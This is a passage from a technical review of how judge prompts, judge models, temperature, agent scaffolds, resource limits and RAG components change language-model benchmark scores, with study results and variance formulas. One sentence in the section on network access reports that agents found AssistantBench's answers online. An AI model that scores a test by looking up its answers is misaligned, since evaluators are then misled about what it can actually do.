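| 4-bit or 16-bit precision | Median 1.7 points, maximum 20.7 | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-9B | *SafetyRepro*, 2026 |
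| Evaluation package | 21.7 and 22.7 points | Qwen2.5-7B | *SafetyRepro*, 2026 |
| Prompt and temperature together | 6 points, not significant | gpt-oss | Epoch AI, 2025–26 |
| API provider, with errors marked wrong | About 40 points | GLM-4.6 | The Decoder, 2025–26 |

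## Evidence on automated judges

An automated judge can accept a correct answer that a strict answer reader would reject, but it adds evaluation variables. The evaluator chooses the judge model, its prompt, the rating scale, the order in which it sees the answers, its temperature and how many times it grades each answer. To separate the effects of these choices from the behaviour of the tested model, researchers grade the same saved answers with different judge settings.

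### Stable averages and unstable verdicts

Grading the same answers twice can change the average score, the individual verdicts or both. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured each kind of change on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The answers to its 500 coding and maths prompts came from GPT-4.1 mini and the baseline, o3-mini, and never changed. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, on a scale from −2 (o3-mini much better) to 2 (GPT-4.1 mini much better). Yorke averaged the two ratings and recorded a win, loss or tie according to the sign. If s̄ is the average rating over all prompts, the benchmark score is

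50 + 25 s̄

so 50 means that the two models are level.

Yorke ran the default judge three times on the same day at temperature 0. The scores were 52.8, 54.2 and 53.5, but an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome between any two runs. The scores stayed close because most of the changes cancelled out, like the churn that Singh measured in compressed models. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, a net shift of seven prompts.

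A larger benchmark would make the average score more stable, but a fifth of the verdicts would still change on every rerun. If each of 105 changes is equally likely to go either way, the net shift is typically about √105 ≈ 10 prompts, or 2% of the benchmark. With ten times as many prompts, about 1,050 verdicts would change and the typical net shift would be 32 prompts, or 0.6%. Changes in individual verdicts matter little to someone comparing two models, but a lot to someone who uses the verdicts as training labels or to flag unsafe answers.

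A rerun changed 43% of the outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5% of those with a clear winner. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal scores, so 21% is probably too high for models whose scores are further apart.

### Arena-Hard's judge under eight sets of instructions

Yorke's main experiment was a full factorial with three variables: whether the judge used Arena-Hard's own criteria or criteria that put accuracy first, whether it reasoned before giving its verdict or returned only a label, and whether its prompt described the task as coding assistance in one sentence or had no description. Yorke ran each combination at least twice.

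| Instructions | Score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (own criteria, with reasoning) | 53.5 | | 21.2% | |
| Default + description | 53.9 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first + description | 53.1 | 28.2% | 19.3% | 7.9 |
| Label only | 49.4 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
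| Label only + description | 49.9 | 37.7% | 7.0% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |
| Accuracy first, label only + description | 49.7 | 44.3% | 3.4% | 32.0 |

The excess is the share of outcomes that differ from the default, minus the average of the two setups' rerun rates. For the label-only judge, it is 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2 = 28.2 points. Without this correction, the accuracy-first criteria would seem to change more than a quarter of the outcomes, although a rerun alone changes about a fifth.

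Only the output format clearly affected the score. Asking for a label alone lowered it by 3.4 to 4.1 points under every combination of the other two variables, so interactions were small, unlike in *SafetyRepro*. GPT-4.1 mini led o3-mini in all four setups with reasoning and fell just behind it in all four without, but the scores without reasoning are too close to 50 to show that o3-mini is better. Most of the outcomes that changed became ties, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The label-only prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

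The accuracy-first criteria and the task description did not change which of the two models ranked higher, and they moved the score by about half a point, which is within the noise. Both still changed more verdicts than a rerun did. The additional changes from the task description came mostly from the maths prompts, which it described incorrectly. On coding prompts, its effect was indistinguishable from that of a rerun. Across all 17 runs, only 26% of the prompts kept the same outcome.

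A model's rank among many others can change even when the instructions stay the same. When Yorke used Arena-Hard's scoring method to rank GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models, it placed 11th, 7th and 11th in the three default runs, because several models ranked near it had scores within about two points of its own.

### The judge's prompt

Changes of wording had much larger effects in Zhang (2026), *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, one of two studies that Yorke cites on judge design. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then classified every response as harmful or not under 12 prompts, all with the same definition of harm. These are the average harmful rates over the six models, calculated from Zhang's results:

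| Variable | Levels | Rated harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Assess each claim / assess the whole response | 10.7% / 13.6% |
| Framing | Expert persona / neutral | 11.4% / 12.9% |
| Wording | Version 1 / version 2 / version 3 | 11.0% / 8.4% / 17.0% |

Structure and framing, the two variables Zhang designed, mattered less than the wording, which was meant to be interchangeable. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 prompts, and it differed by up to 20.1 points between prompts that varied only in wording. The third wording was the strictest in all four combinations of structure and framing. Zhang points to its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", but the neutral prompts show the same pattern without a persona, so something else in the wording must contribute.

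Copyright requests account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the overall average moved, because they make up a quarter of the benchmark and their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, so an evaluator who left out copyright would find this judge much less sensitive to its prompt.

The ranking of the six models was fairly stable. DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe, and only two of the 15 pairs swapped places, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GLM-5 and with Kimi K2.5. But the gaps between their harmful rates changed a great deal. DeepSeek V3's rate was 10 points above GPT-4.1's under one prompt and 32 points above it under another, because GPT-4.1's rate hardly depended on the prompt.

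A judge's accuracy can also stay the same while its errors change direction. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the other study that Yorke cites, had 10 judge models mark 600 answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answers to hand. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely depended on how detailed the prompt was. But the share of errors that consisted of accepting a wrong answer fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with the longest. If a judge makes errors on a share e of the answers, and a share L of those errors are lenient, it raises the tested model's score by

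e × (2L − 1)

With e at 3.5%, that is about 2.2 points for the short prompt and 0.2 for the long one. So a prompt change whose effect on accuracy looks negligible can use up an entire 2-point margin.

The prompt's effect can depend on the rest of the configuration. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on plans for using software tools. It measured how closely a judge's scores agreed with those of a program that compared each plan with a reference on the same four criteria. When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama-3.3-70B, a prompt that defined each criterion and score gave 4.8 to 6.5 points more agreement than a free-form prompt. When QwQ-32B judged plans by the much weaker SmolLM3-3B, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but on hard requests the free-form prompt did better by 0.8 points. The judge and the plan-writing model both changed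 between the two tests, so either could explain the different results.

The structured prompt also told the judge which rules the program follows, such as ignoring parameter values. So some of the gain may come from the judge imitating the program more closely, not from judging better. On 120 hard plans that a person checked, QwQ-32B agreed most closely with the program, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed most closely with the person.

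*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a much smaller test. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared pairs of answers to 10 questions, 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Yagubyan's other results suggest that a majority of 20 trials matches the long-run verdict about 97% of the time, so chance alone would explain only about one of the five. One prompt added step-by-step instructions, so the test did not isolate the effect of rewording. Ten questions are enough to show that the prompt can change the verdict, but too few to estimate how often it does.

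The information in a judge's prompt can matter more than the prompt's wording. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2's average marking error was about 0.19 without a reference solution, 0.11 with a correct one and 0.36 with a false one.

### Which model judges

Vaugrante and Hagendorff describe the judge model as the main source of variation. This holds for the right-or-wrong task, where replacing the model changed 4.1% of verdicts on average, compared with 2.5% for changing the prompt's level of detail and 2.0% for changing reasoning effort. The 2.0% was not statistically significant, and rerunning the judge with the same settings may change as many verdicts. On the 47 most disputed answers, replacing the model changed 36.5% of verdicts.

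Yorke's comparison is less controlled, because software and generation settings also differed between the judges, but it again shows individual verdicts changing much more than the average score. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the Arena-Hard score by 0.2 points but changed 38% of outcomes, about 19 percentage points more than a repeat of the default. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0 points and changed 35% of outcomes. Judges that disagree about particular answers would produce this pattern, as in the item-by-judge interaction that Messing found.

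Zhang also compared three judge models, but gave them different prompts, so their overall rates don't show which judge is strictest. GLM-5 rated 14.2% of responses harmful, against 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 received every version 3 prompt, and it was more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated 17.0% harmful under those same prompts in the main experiment.

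Changing the judge model can affect rankings more than rerunning the same judge. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, checked 15 expected orderings of models. Twelve held in every rerun of the main judge at temperature 0, but only eight held across all four judges. Choosing the judge that did best on another benchmark does not solve this problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ranked 21 judge models on three benchmarks, and some moved by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

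### Rating scale and answer order

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their 10 judge models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. They tested every combination of three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), then converted all ratings to the 1-to-7 scale and compared them with human ratings. Changing only the scale moved the mean toxicity rating by 0.19 points on average and by up to 0.93. Changing the judge model had a smaller average effect of 0.15 points.

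Nearly all of the effect of switching scales came from the −3 to 3 scale. Judges using it rated toxicity too high, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Without that scale, the average effect of switching was only 0.07 points. As with the single MMLU template in Messing's experiment, one badly chosen level determined whether the variable looked important. For sentiment, where −3 to 3 makes more sense, the scale changed the average by only 0.06 points.

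Answer order affects verdicts in pairwise comparisons, but repeated runs in the same order cannot detect this effect. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict on every rerun, even though swapping the answers would reverse it. Norman and colleagues found that judges with high consistency between runs often had a severe preference for one position.

Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 72% of 29 questions. But "A" in the paper means both the answer shown first and the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, so the result may partly reflect GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own writing. Arena-Hard judges every pair in both orders and averages the results, which doubles the number of judge calls. Order has only two levels, so this is practical, and it is safer than fixing the order.

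### Temperature and repeated runs

Temperature has had little effect on average results. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, tested it together with other variables. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B rated 1,120 short answers from 0 (a clear "no") to 10 (a clear "yes") at three temperatures, with original and reworded questions and answers:

| Change | Average absolute change in rating | Rank correlation |
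|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 to 0.7 | 0.09 | not given |
| Reworded question | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Reworded answer | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Other judge model | not given | 0.86 |

The rewording changed the material being judged rather than the judge's instructions, so the results do not compare temperature with prompt design. The task was also easy, which may explain why temperature had so little effect.

Other experiments also found that temperature had little effect. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement with human ratings hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0. In the physics study, marking error without a solution stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. In *AgentJudgeBench*, agreement moved by at most 0.6 points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for one pairing of judge and plan-writing model, and by at most 0.25 points for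 another. With more than 3,700 plans at each level of difficulty, even the larger difference would pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin.

Verma and colleagues treat the 0.6 points as an upper limit on how much judgements vary between runs. That does not follow, because individual judgements can change in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. A small test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows this. A judge scored each of 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of the five scores rose from 0.07 points at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, while the correlation between the average scores and the intended levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88.

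Lower temperatures therefore make verdicts more repeatable, but not always by much. In Yagubyan's experiment, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of verdicts that disagreed with the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari found rates of change at temperature 0 from 0.13% for a Claude Haiku judge to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yorke's 21.2% is higher, while the label-only judges changed 2% to 7% of outcomes. Long reasoning may partly explain this gap, since it gives a small rounding difference more text in which to grow.

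Temperature also interacts with the number of runs. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports these accuracies for a judge choosing among four responses:

| | One run | Eight runs combined |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| Temperature 1 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

An evaluator who tested temperature with single runs would find no effect and might fix it at 0. With eight runs, that choice would lower accuracy by 4.4 points, presumably because repeats at temperature 0 tend to make the same mistakes.

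Less stable comparisons need more repeated runs. For Yagubyan's judges at temperature 1, the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs.

This evidence supports fixing the judge's temperature and recording it when the result is an average score from one pass over many items. The case is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because most of them measured the judge's agreement or accuracy, not the tested model's score. The results on prompt detail showed that a judge's leniency can change while its accuracy stays the same. An evaluator can check whether temperature affects the results by regrading a few hundred saved answers from each tested model at two temperatures and comparing the scores and the gaps between models.

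Fixing the temperature, even at 0, does not stop individual verdicts from changing when the judge is rerun. In Yorke's experiment, the share that changed ranged from 2% to 21% across setups with the same judge model and the same answers. The evaluator therefore has to rerun the judge unchanged in each setup to measure how many verdicts change.

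## Evidence on agents: scaffolds, budgets and test environments

Evaluators can regrade saved answers with a new judge, but changing most variables in an agent test means running the whole task again. An agent picks each action after seeing the result of the last one, so a new tool or a tighter limit can change what it does within a few steps.

These runs are expensive. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. The average cost of one evaluation ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, to over $450 for Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites. At $450 each, the 16-run half-fraction described earlier would cost $7,200 per model, before any repeats.

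### The model or the whole agent

Some choices in an agent test, such as the scaffold, can be part of what is being tested. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied option order) gives the example of two models that score 62 and 58. If both ran in the same scaffold, the gap is between the models within that scaffold. If each ran in a scaffold built for it, the gap is between two complete agents, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the models.

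Applied to the main variables in an agent test, their distinction gives roughly this:

| Variable | When comparing models | When comparing complete agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold (prompts, planning, memory of earlier steps) | Same for all | Part of the agent |
| Tools, and the software that reads tool calls | Same or equivalent | Usually part of the agent |
| Reasoning effort | Same or equivalent | Part of the agent |
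| Limits on tokens, time and money | Same for all | Same for all |
| Number of scored attempts | Same for all | Same for all |
| Computer memory and processors | Same for all | Same for all |
| Network access | Same for all | Same for all |

A difference that is neither part of the agent nor a declared condition of the test confounds the comparison. The tools given to each agent may have to be equivalent rather than identical. OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls requires the developer to mark every parameter as required, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of the standard format for describing tools. The same tool can therefore need two descriptions, and the evaluator has to record how one translates into the other.

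Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for each combination of model and agent. This is sensible, because Messing found an interaction between model and scaffold when reanalysing this set of command-line tasks.

### Limits that matter only when they bind

A limit binds when an agent would have used more than it allows. Suppose that a model can solve a task if it has r minutes, and that the time limit is L. If the agent doesn't know the limit and so doesn't plan around it, its score is the share of tasks that it can solve with r ≤ L. Raising the limit from L₁ to L₂ then adds

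Pr(solvable and L₁ < r ≤ L₂)

This is zero if no solvable task needs an amount of time between the two levels, however much the limit matters elsewhere. In this invented example, model B works more slowly but solves more in the end:

| Time limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42% | 25% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 44% |
| 4 hours | 52% | 58% |
| 8 hours | 52% | 58% |

A two-level screen of the time limit at 4 and 8 hours shows no effect on either model. That holds within this range, but an evaluator who then stopped varying the limit and set it to one hour to save money would reverse the models' ranking. A screen at 15 minutes and 8 hours shows effects of 10 and 33 points but not where scores level off, which the evaluator needs to know to choose a limit.

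Thresholds also create interactions. A scaffold that checks its work takes more steps, which raises r. Like the step-by-step template in the first section, it may raise scores under a generous limit but lower them under a tight one.

Evaluators can often use existing logs to work out how a different time or token limit would change the score, without extra runs. If agents can't see the limit, a successful attempt that took 70 minutes would have failed with a one-hour limit, so one set of runs at 8 hours gives the score at every shorter limit. Only attempts that hit the limit can benefit from a higher one, so if 1% of attempts time out, a longer limit can add at most one percentage point, apart from noise.

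Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives every task 8 hours, which the strongest models rarely or never use up. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks and also exceeded its output length limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A limit that has almost no effect on one model can constrain another, so evaluators have to check each model's logs.

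### Memory, network access and faulty tasks

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a controlled test of hardware limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a hard ceiling and stopped any task that went over it, even briefly, while the official leaderboard's system tolerated short overruns. Anthropic ran one Claude model at six settings, from the strict ceiling (1×) to no limit, and kept everything else the same:

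| Ceiling | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | |
| 3× | 2.1% | About +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

The variable would probably have seemed unimportant in a screen that compared 1× with 3×, but it would have ranked among the important ones in a screen that compared 1× with no limit.

Anthropic interprets the results to mean that resources up to 3× only prevent crashes, mostly in attempts that would have failed anyway, and that more than 3× makes the test easier. It recommends a guaranteed amount and a higher ceiling, far enough apart to prevent crashes but close enough that scores at the two are "within noise of each other". Using noise as the criterion repeats the mistake Schuirmann found in drug trials, because a noisier experiment would justify a wider gap between the two amounts. The 2-point change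 from 1× to 3× has p = 0.40, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 90% interval from about −2 to +6. The data therefore can't show that this change is negligible, even with a margin of 5 points. They are also too noisy to show that the effect starts at 3× rather than growing steadily. The evidence for the 6-point total change is much stronger.

The effects of memory limits are harder to see in logs than those of time limits. When the limit went from 3× to none, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4. Some of that difference may be noise, but it is also plausible that an agent short of memory sometimes gives up on an approach that would have worked, rather than crashing.

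Models also differ in their approach. On a task that involves fitting a statistical network, some models first install a large set of data-science packages and, if the memory limit is tight, run out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library. Anthropic found that more resources helped its other models too, but by different amounts, and these unequal gains can change a ranking.

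The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That estimate is within a 2-point margin, but its confidence interval may extend beyond it. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but didn't measure this.

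Network access can raise a score by letting the agent look up the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, where an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reran two versions of SWE-bench with each project's history removed and the network blocked, except for approved sources of software packages. Blocking those sources as well would have made the test less realistic, since real programmers install packages.

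Faults in the tasks mostly affect all agents in the same direction. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed these, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.958, which corresponds to a typical move of about 1.6 places. The old version is therefore still fairly reliable for identifying which agents are near the top, but not which is first, and its scores are a poor measure of how much any agent can do.

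### Scaffolds and reasoning effort

Kapoor and colleagues compared two scaffolds on each of three benchmarks, using models that had run in both. On Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A leaderboard that uses only one of these scaffolds therefore favours one company's models. Scaffolds also helped some models and hurt others in Gringras's safety tests.

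On the other two benchmarks, a scaffold built for the benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. It won 11 of 12 comparisons on a short version of SWE-bench and 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. If the scaffolds were equally good, it would still win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time, so the CORE-Bench Hard result is only suggestive.

They also report that on Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in the BrowserUse scaffold cost $1,577, about nine times as much, although their accuracies were only two percentage points apart. Because the model and the scaffold both changed, this comparison can't show how much of the cost difference either one caused.

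The finding on reasoning effort is the one most likely to mislead. According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the detailed result is that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. That is about what chance would produce if effort had no effect, since half of the untied comparisons would come out lower and every tie would add to the total. Effort may still matter, because the count ignores the size of each difference, and large gains on some benchmarks could offset large losses on others. The effort levels may also have been too close together to show a difference, since "high" effort for Anthropic's models meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

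Some scaffold effects are errors. One scaffold for TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, included test tasks among its worked examples, which Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after they had paid for the runs. On AssistantBench, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if the agent couldn't find the answer, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and set a flag. Some models followed the scaffold's instructions and lost marks for explaining why they had abstained. Both errors would appear as scaffold effects in an experiment, and identifying them as bugs requires reading the transcripts.

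### Repeated runs and changed conditions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing and work with files, and on 26 airline tasks from TAU-bench. It excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

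If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Scores were low for all 15 models and improved little between older and newer ones. The true values are probably even lower, because five attempts can't split evenly, so an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

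Inconsistency makes the number of attempts an important variable. Suppose that one agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and another has a 60% chance on every task:

| Scoring rule | Same 60% every time | 60% chance on each task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five | 60% | 8% |

The agents tie under the first rule, but a different agent wins by a wide margin under each of the other two. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), based partly on an earlier version of the same research, urges the US standards institute to make repeated runs a basic requirement of a test rather than an optional setting.

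The team then made tool calls fail, changed the format of data and tool descriptions, and reworded the instructions with abbreviations and typos like those of a real user. Most models did nearly as well with the failures and new formats as without them. Rewording affected some models much more than others, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different search.

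It would be a mistake to conclude that tool failures are negligible. The published procedure triggers a fault in 20% of calls, but then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls where the agent actually sees a failure is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

An agent that makes 20 calls has about a one in three chance of meeting even one. The level may have been too mild to matter, as with the 8-hour time limit. Twenty-six tasks are also far too few to establish a 2-point margin, which took about 2,700 paired items in the earlier calculation. The rewording result is more credible evidence of a real interaction with the model, although on TAU-bench the simulated customer can also adopt the new style, so rewording can change more than the initial instruction.

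### A retrieval system with eight parts

Retrieval-augmented generation means that a system searches a collection of documents and gives what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, studied how eight parts of such a system work together:

| Part | What it does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Turns text into numbers that represent its meaning | 4 |
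| Chunking | Splits documents into passages | 4 |
| Enrichment | Adds summaries or context to passages | 4 |
| Retrieval | Searches by meaning, with or without keywords | 3 |
| Query augmentation | Expands, rewrites or splits the question | 5 |
| Reranking | Reorders the passages found | 4 |
| Compression | Shortens the passages | 2 |
| Agentic gate | Checks the evidence or a draft answer, and may try again | 4 |

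These make 30,720 configurations, which would have cost around $600,000 to run. The team used an algorithm to choose 242 that would let a regression estimate the effects most precisely, and completed 167 of them.

Tested one at a time, three changes to the search stage raised its quality score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.084, 0.062 and 0.046 from a baseline of 0.412. These gains add up to 47%, but a system with all three changes gained only 17%. One likely reason is that two of the changes overlap. Reranking and switching off a rule that favours variety both move the best passages to the top, so the second change has less left to fix. But the combined system also differed from the baseline in other ways, some of which may have lowered the score.

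The second outcome was faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that a judge found to be supported by the retrieved passages. The gain predicted from separate tests was 28%, and the best complete system gained 32%. The effects therefore look nearly additive, but the 32% may be too high because picking the best of many systems tends to exaggerate its gain.

Which parts mattered also depended on the outcome measured. Embedding had the largest main effect on search quality but almost none on faithfulness. The agentic gate had almost no effect on search quality but was one of the two most important variables for faithfulness, so an evaluator who screened on search quality alone would have dropped it.

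The largest interaction in the faithfulness data was between query augmentation and the agentic gate, which accounted for 19% of the variance not explained by the model's other terms (partial η² = 0.191). But the analysis treated the results as independent, even though the same questions appeared in every configuration. When the team reanalysed a subset of the data and allowed for differences between questions, the interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.37).

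Levy and colleagues then ran all 20 combinations of the two variables, holding the other six parts constant, with 43 questions and three random seeds. The interaction was significant (p = 0.007), with a partial η² of 0.033. They treat this result as replacing the earlier figure. Before the study, they had set a threshold that interactions between all eight parts should explain at least 20% of the variance in faithfulness. They report that the results did not meet it.

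The drop from 0.191 to 0.033 exaggerates how much the effect shrank. The first figure appears to come from averages over several answers, and the second comes from individual answers, which are much noisier. Within a single dataset, all the interactions together had a partial η² of 0.43 for averages and 0.04 for individual answers. In Messing's safety data, the shares also depended on whether they described one verdict or an average.

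Percentage points are a better guide to what an evaluator would lose. In the follow-up, 10 of the 20 combinations scored at least 2 points away from the sum of their main effects. Splitting the question into parts scored 5.0 points below that sum when there was no gate, and 4.7 points above it when a gate drafted several answers and verified them. The apparent benefit of splitting questions therefore differs by 9.7 points between the two settings. Someone who tested splitting alone, on a system without a gate, could easily reject an option that is worth having in the full system. These estimates come from only 43 questions, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

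The effect of an unmatched evaluation variable can also be mistaken for a benefit of the system. In a comparison of complete systems, one with an agentic gate had a faithfulness of 91%, against 74% for a simpler one, but the two used different prompts for writing the answer. In a separate check on a larger collection of documents, switching between those prompts changed the first system's faithfulness by 17.5 points, about the same as the gap between the two systems.

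Which system works better also depends on the size of the document collection. The simpler system had better search quality with 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but the more elaborate one was better from 25,000 upwards and led by 13.7% at 200,000. Someone who screened the systems on a small collection would have picked the wrong one for a large collection.

Levy and colleagues also took the shortcut they warn against. They left out 63 of the planned runs, all using the enrichment method GraphRAG, because a separate test had found that the method didn't improve search quality. They never measured its effect on faithfulness or tested it in combination with the other parts.

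## Varying every variable at random instead of dropping some

Levy and colleagues left out GraphRAG because of one separate test, which is risky. An evaluator can avoid this risk by setting every variable at random, repeating the test with new random settings, and reporting the average. The evaluator then doesn't have to assume that any variable is negligible, because the error bar reflects the variation from all of them.

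The idea is older than language-model benchmarks. In psychology, *Metastudies for robust tests of theory* describes "radical randomization", which means randomising many features of an experiment at once to test whether an effect is robust. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gave similar advice to people who compare training methods. Their ideal comparison repeats everything, including the compute-intensive search for good training settings. When they searched only once, randomising more of the other variables brought the comparison closer to that ideal, with 51 times less computation. This saving doesn't apply to testing a finished model, which involves no such search.

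*State of What Art?* called for testing language models on many paraphrased prompts. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark of multi-document tasks for these models, draws its prompt settings at random.

### One draw per run or one draw per item

An evaluator can draw one configuration for a whole run or a new one for each item. Suppose that the target is a model's accuracy on m given items, averaged over all configurations. Configuration c shifts the chance of a right answer on item k by

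a(c) + b_k(c)

where a(c) is the same for every item and b_k(c) is specific to item k. Call their variances σ²_a and σ²_b, let σ²_e be the variance from chance, and assume that b_k and the chance errors are independent between items.

If all the items share one configuration, they all get the same a(c), so averaging over items leaves it whole:

variance = σ²_a + (σ²_b + σ²_e)/m

If each item has its own independent draw, the values of a(c) differ between items and average out with everything else:

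variance = (σ²_a + σ²_b + σ²_e)/m

Repeating the run n times with fresh draws divides both variances by n. With invented values of 16 squared points for σ²_a and 600 for the other two together, the standard errors are:

| Items | One configuration per run | One configuration per item | Shared-configuration runs needed to match one run with a draw per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 points | 2.5 points | 4 |
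| 500 | 4.1 points | 1.1 points | 14 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 points | 0.6 points | 53 |

Both kinds of run use one answer per item, so the added precision requires no more answers. An evaluator comparing two models should give both the same configuration on each item. Effects that the models share then cancel, and effects that differ between them average out over the items.

### Instance-level randomization

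Li, Wu and colleagues call this method instance-level randomization and tested it with four variables: worked examples, task description, prompt format and option labels. Their results had been very unstable with fixed settings. On HellaSwag, Qwen2.5-7B ranked anywhere from first to sixth among seven models across nine settings. Even the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 varied by up to 12 points across eight sets of worked examples.

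Their derivation splits the variance of an average over several runs into the variance of each item, the covariance between items in the same run, and the covariance between runs. Separate draws should mostly reduce the covariance between items, which is where σ²_a enters. They measured each part with shared and with separate settings:

| | Winogrande: shared | Winogrande: separate | HellaSwag: shared | HellaSwag: separate |
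|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between items | 0.177 | 0.091 | 0.457 | 0.119 |
| Correlation between runs | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.213 | 0.161 |
| Variance of one item | 0.207 | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.197 |

They report that reducing the standard deviation of the average to 2 points took about 6.5 runs with earlier methods and about 3 with theirs, which is why they claim similar robustness for less than half the compute. But their method varied several variables instead of one, and also drew their values separately for each item. Varying several variables without separate draws already helped, so the separate draws explain only part of the reduction in runs.

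The saving could also be larger on bigger benchmarks. If the runs are independent, 6.5 and 3 runs imply single-run standard deviations of 5.1 and 3.5 points. The samples had only 100 items per dataset or subset, so much of the 3.5 points is probably chance variation that more items would reduce.

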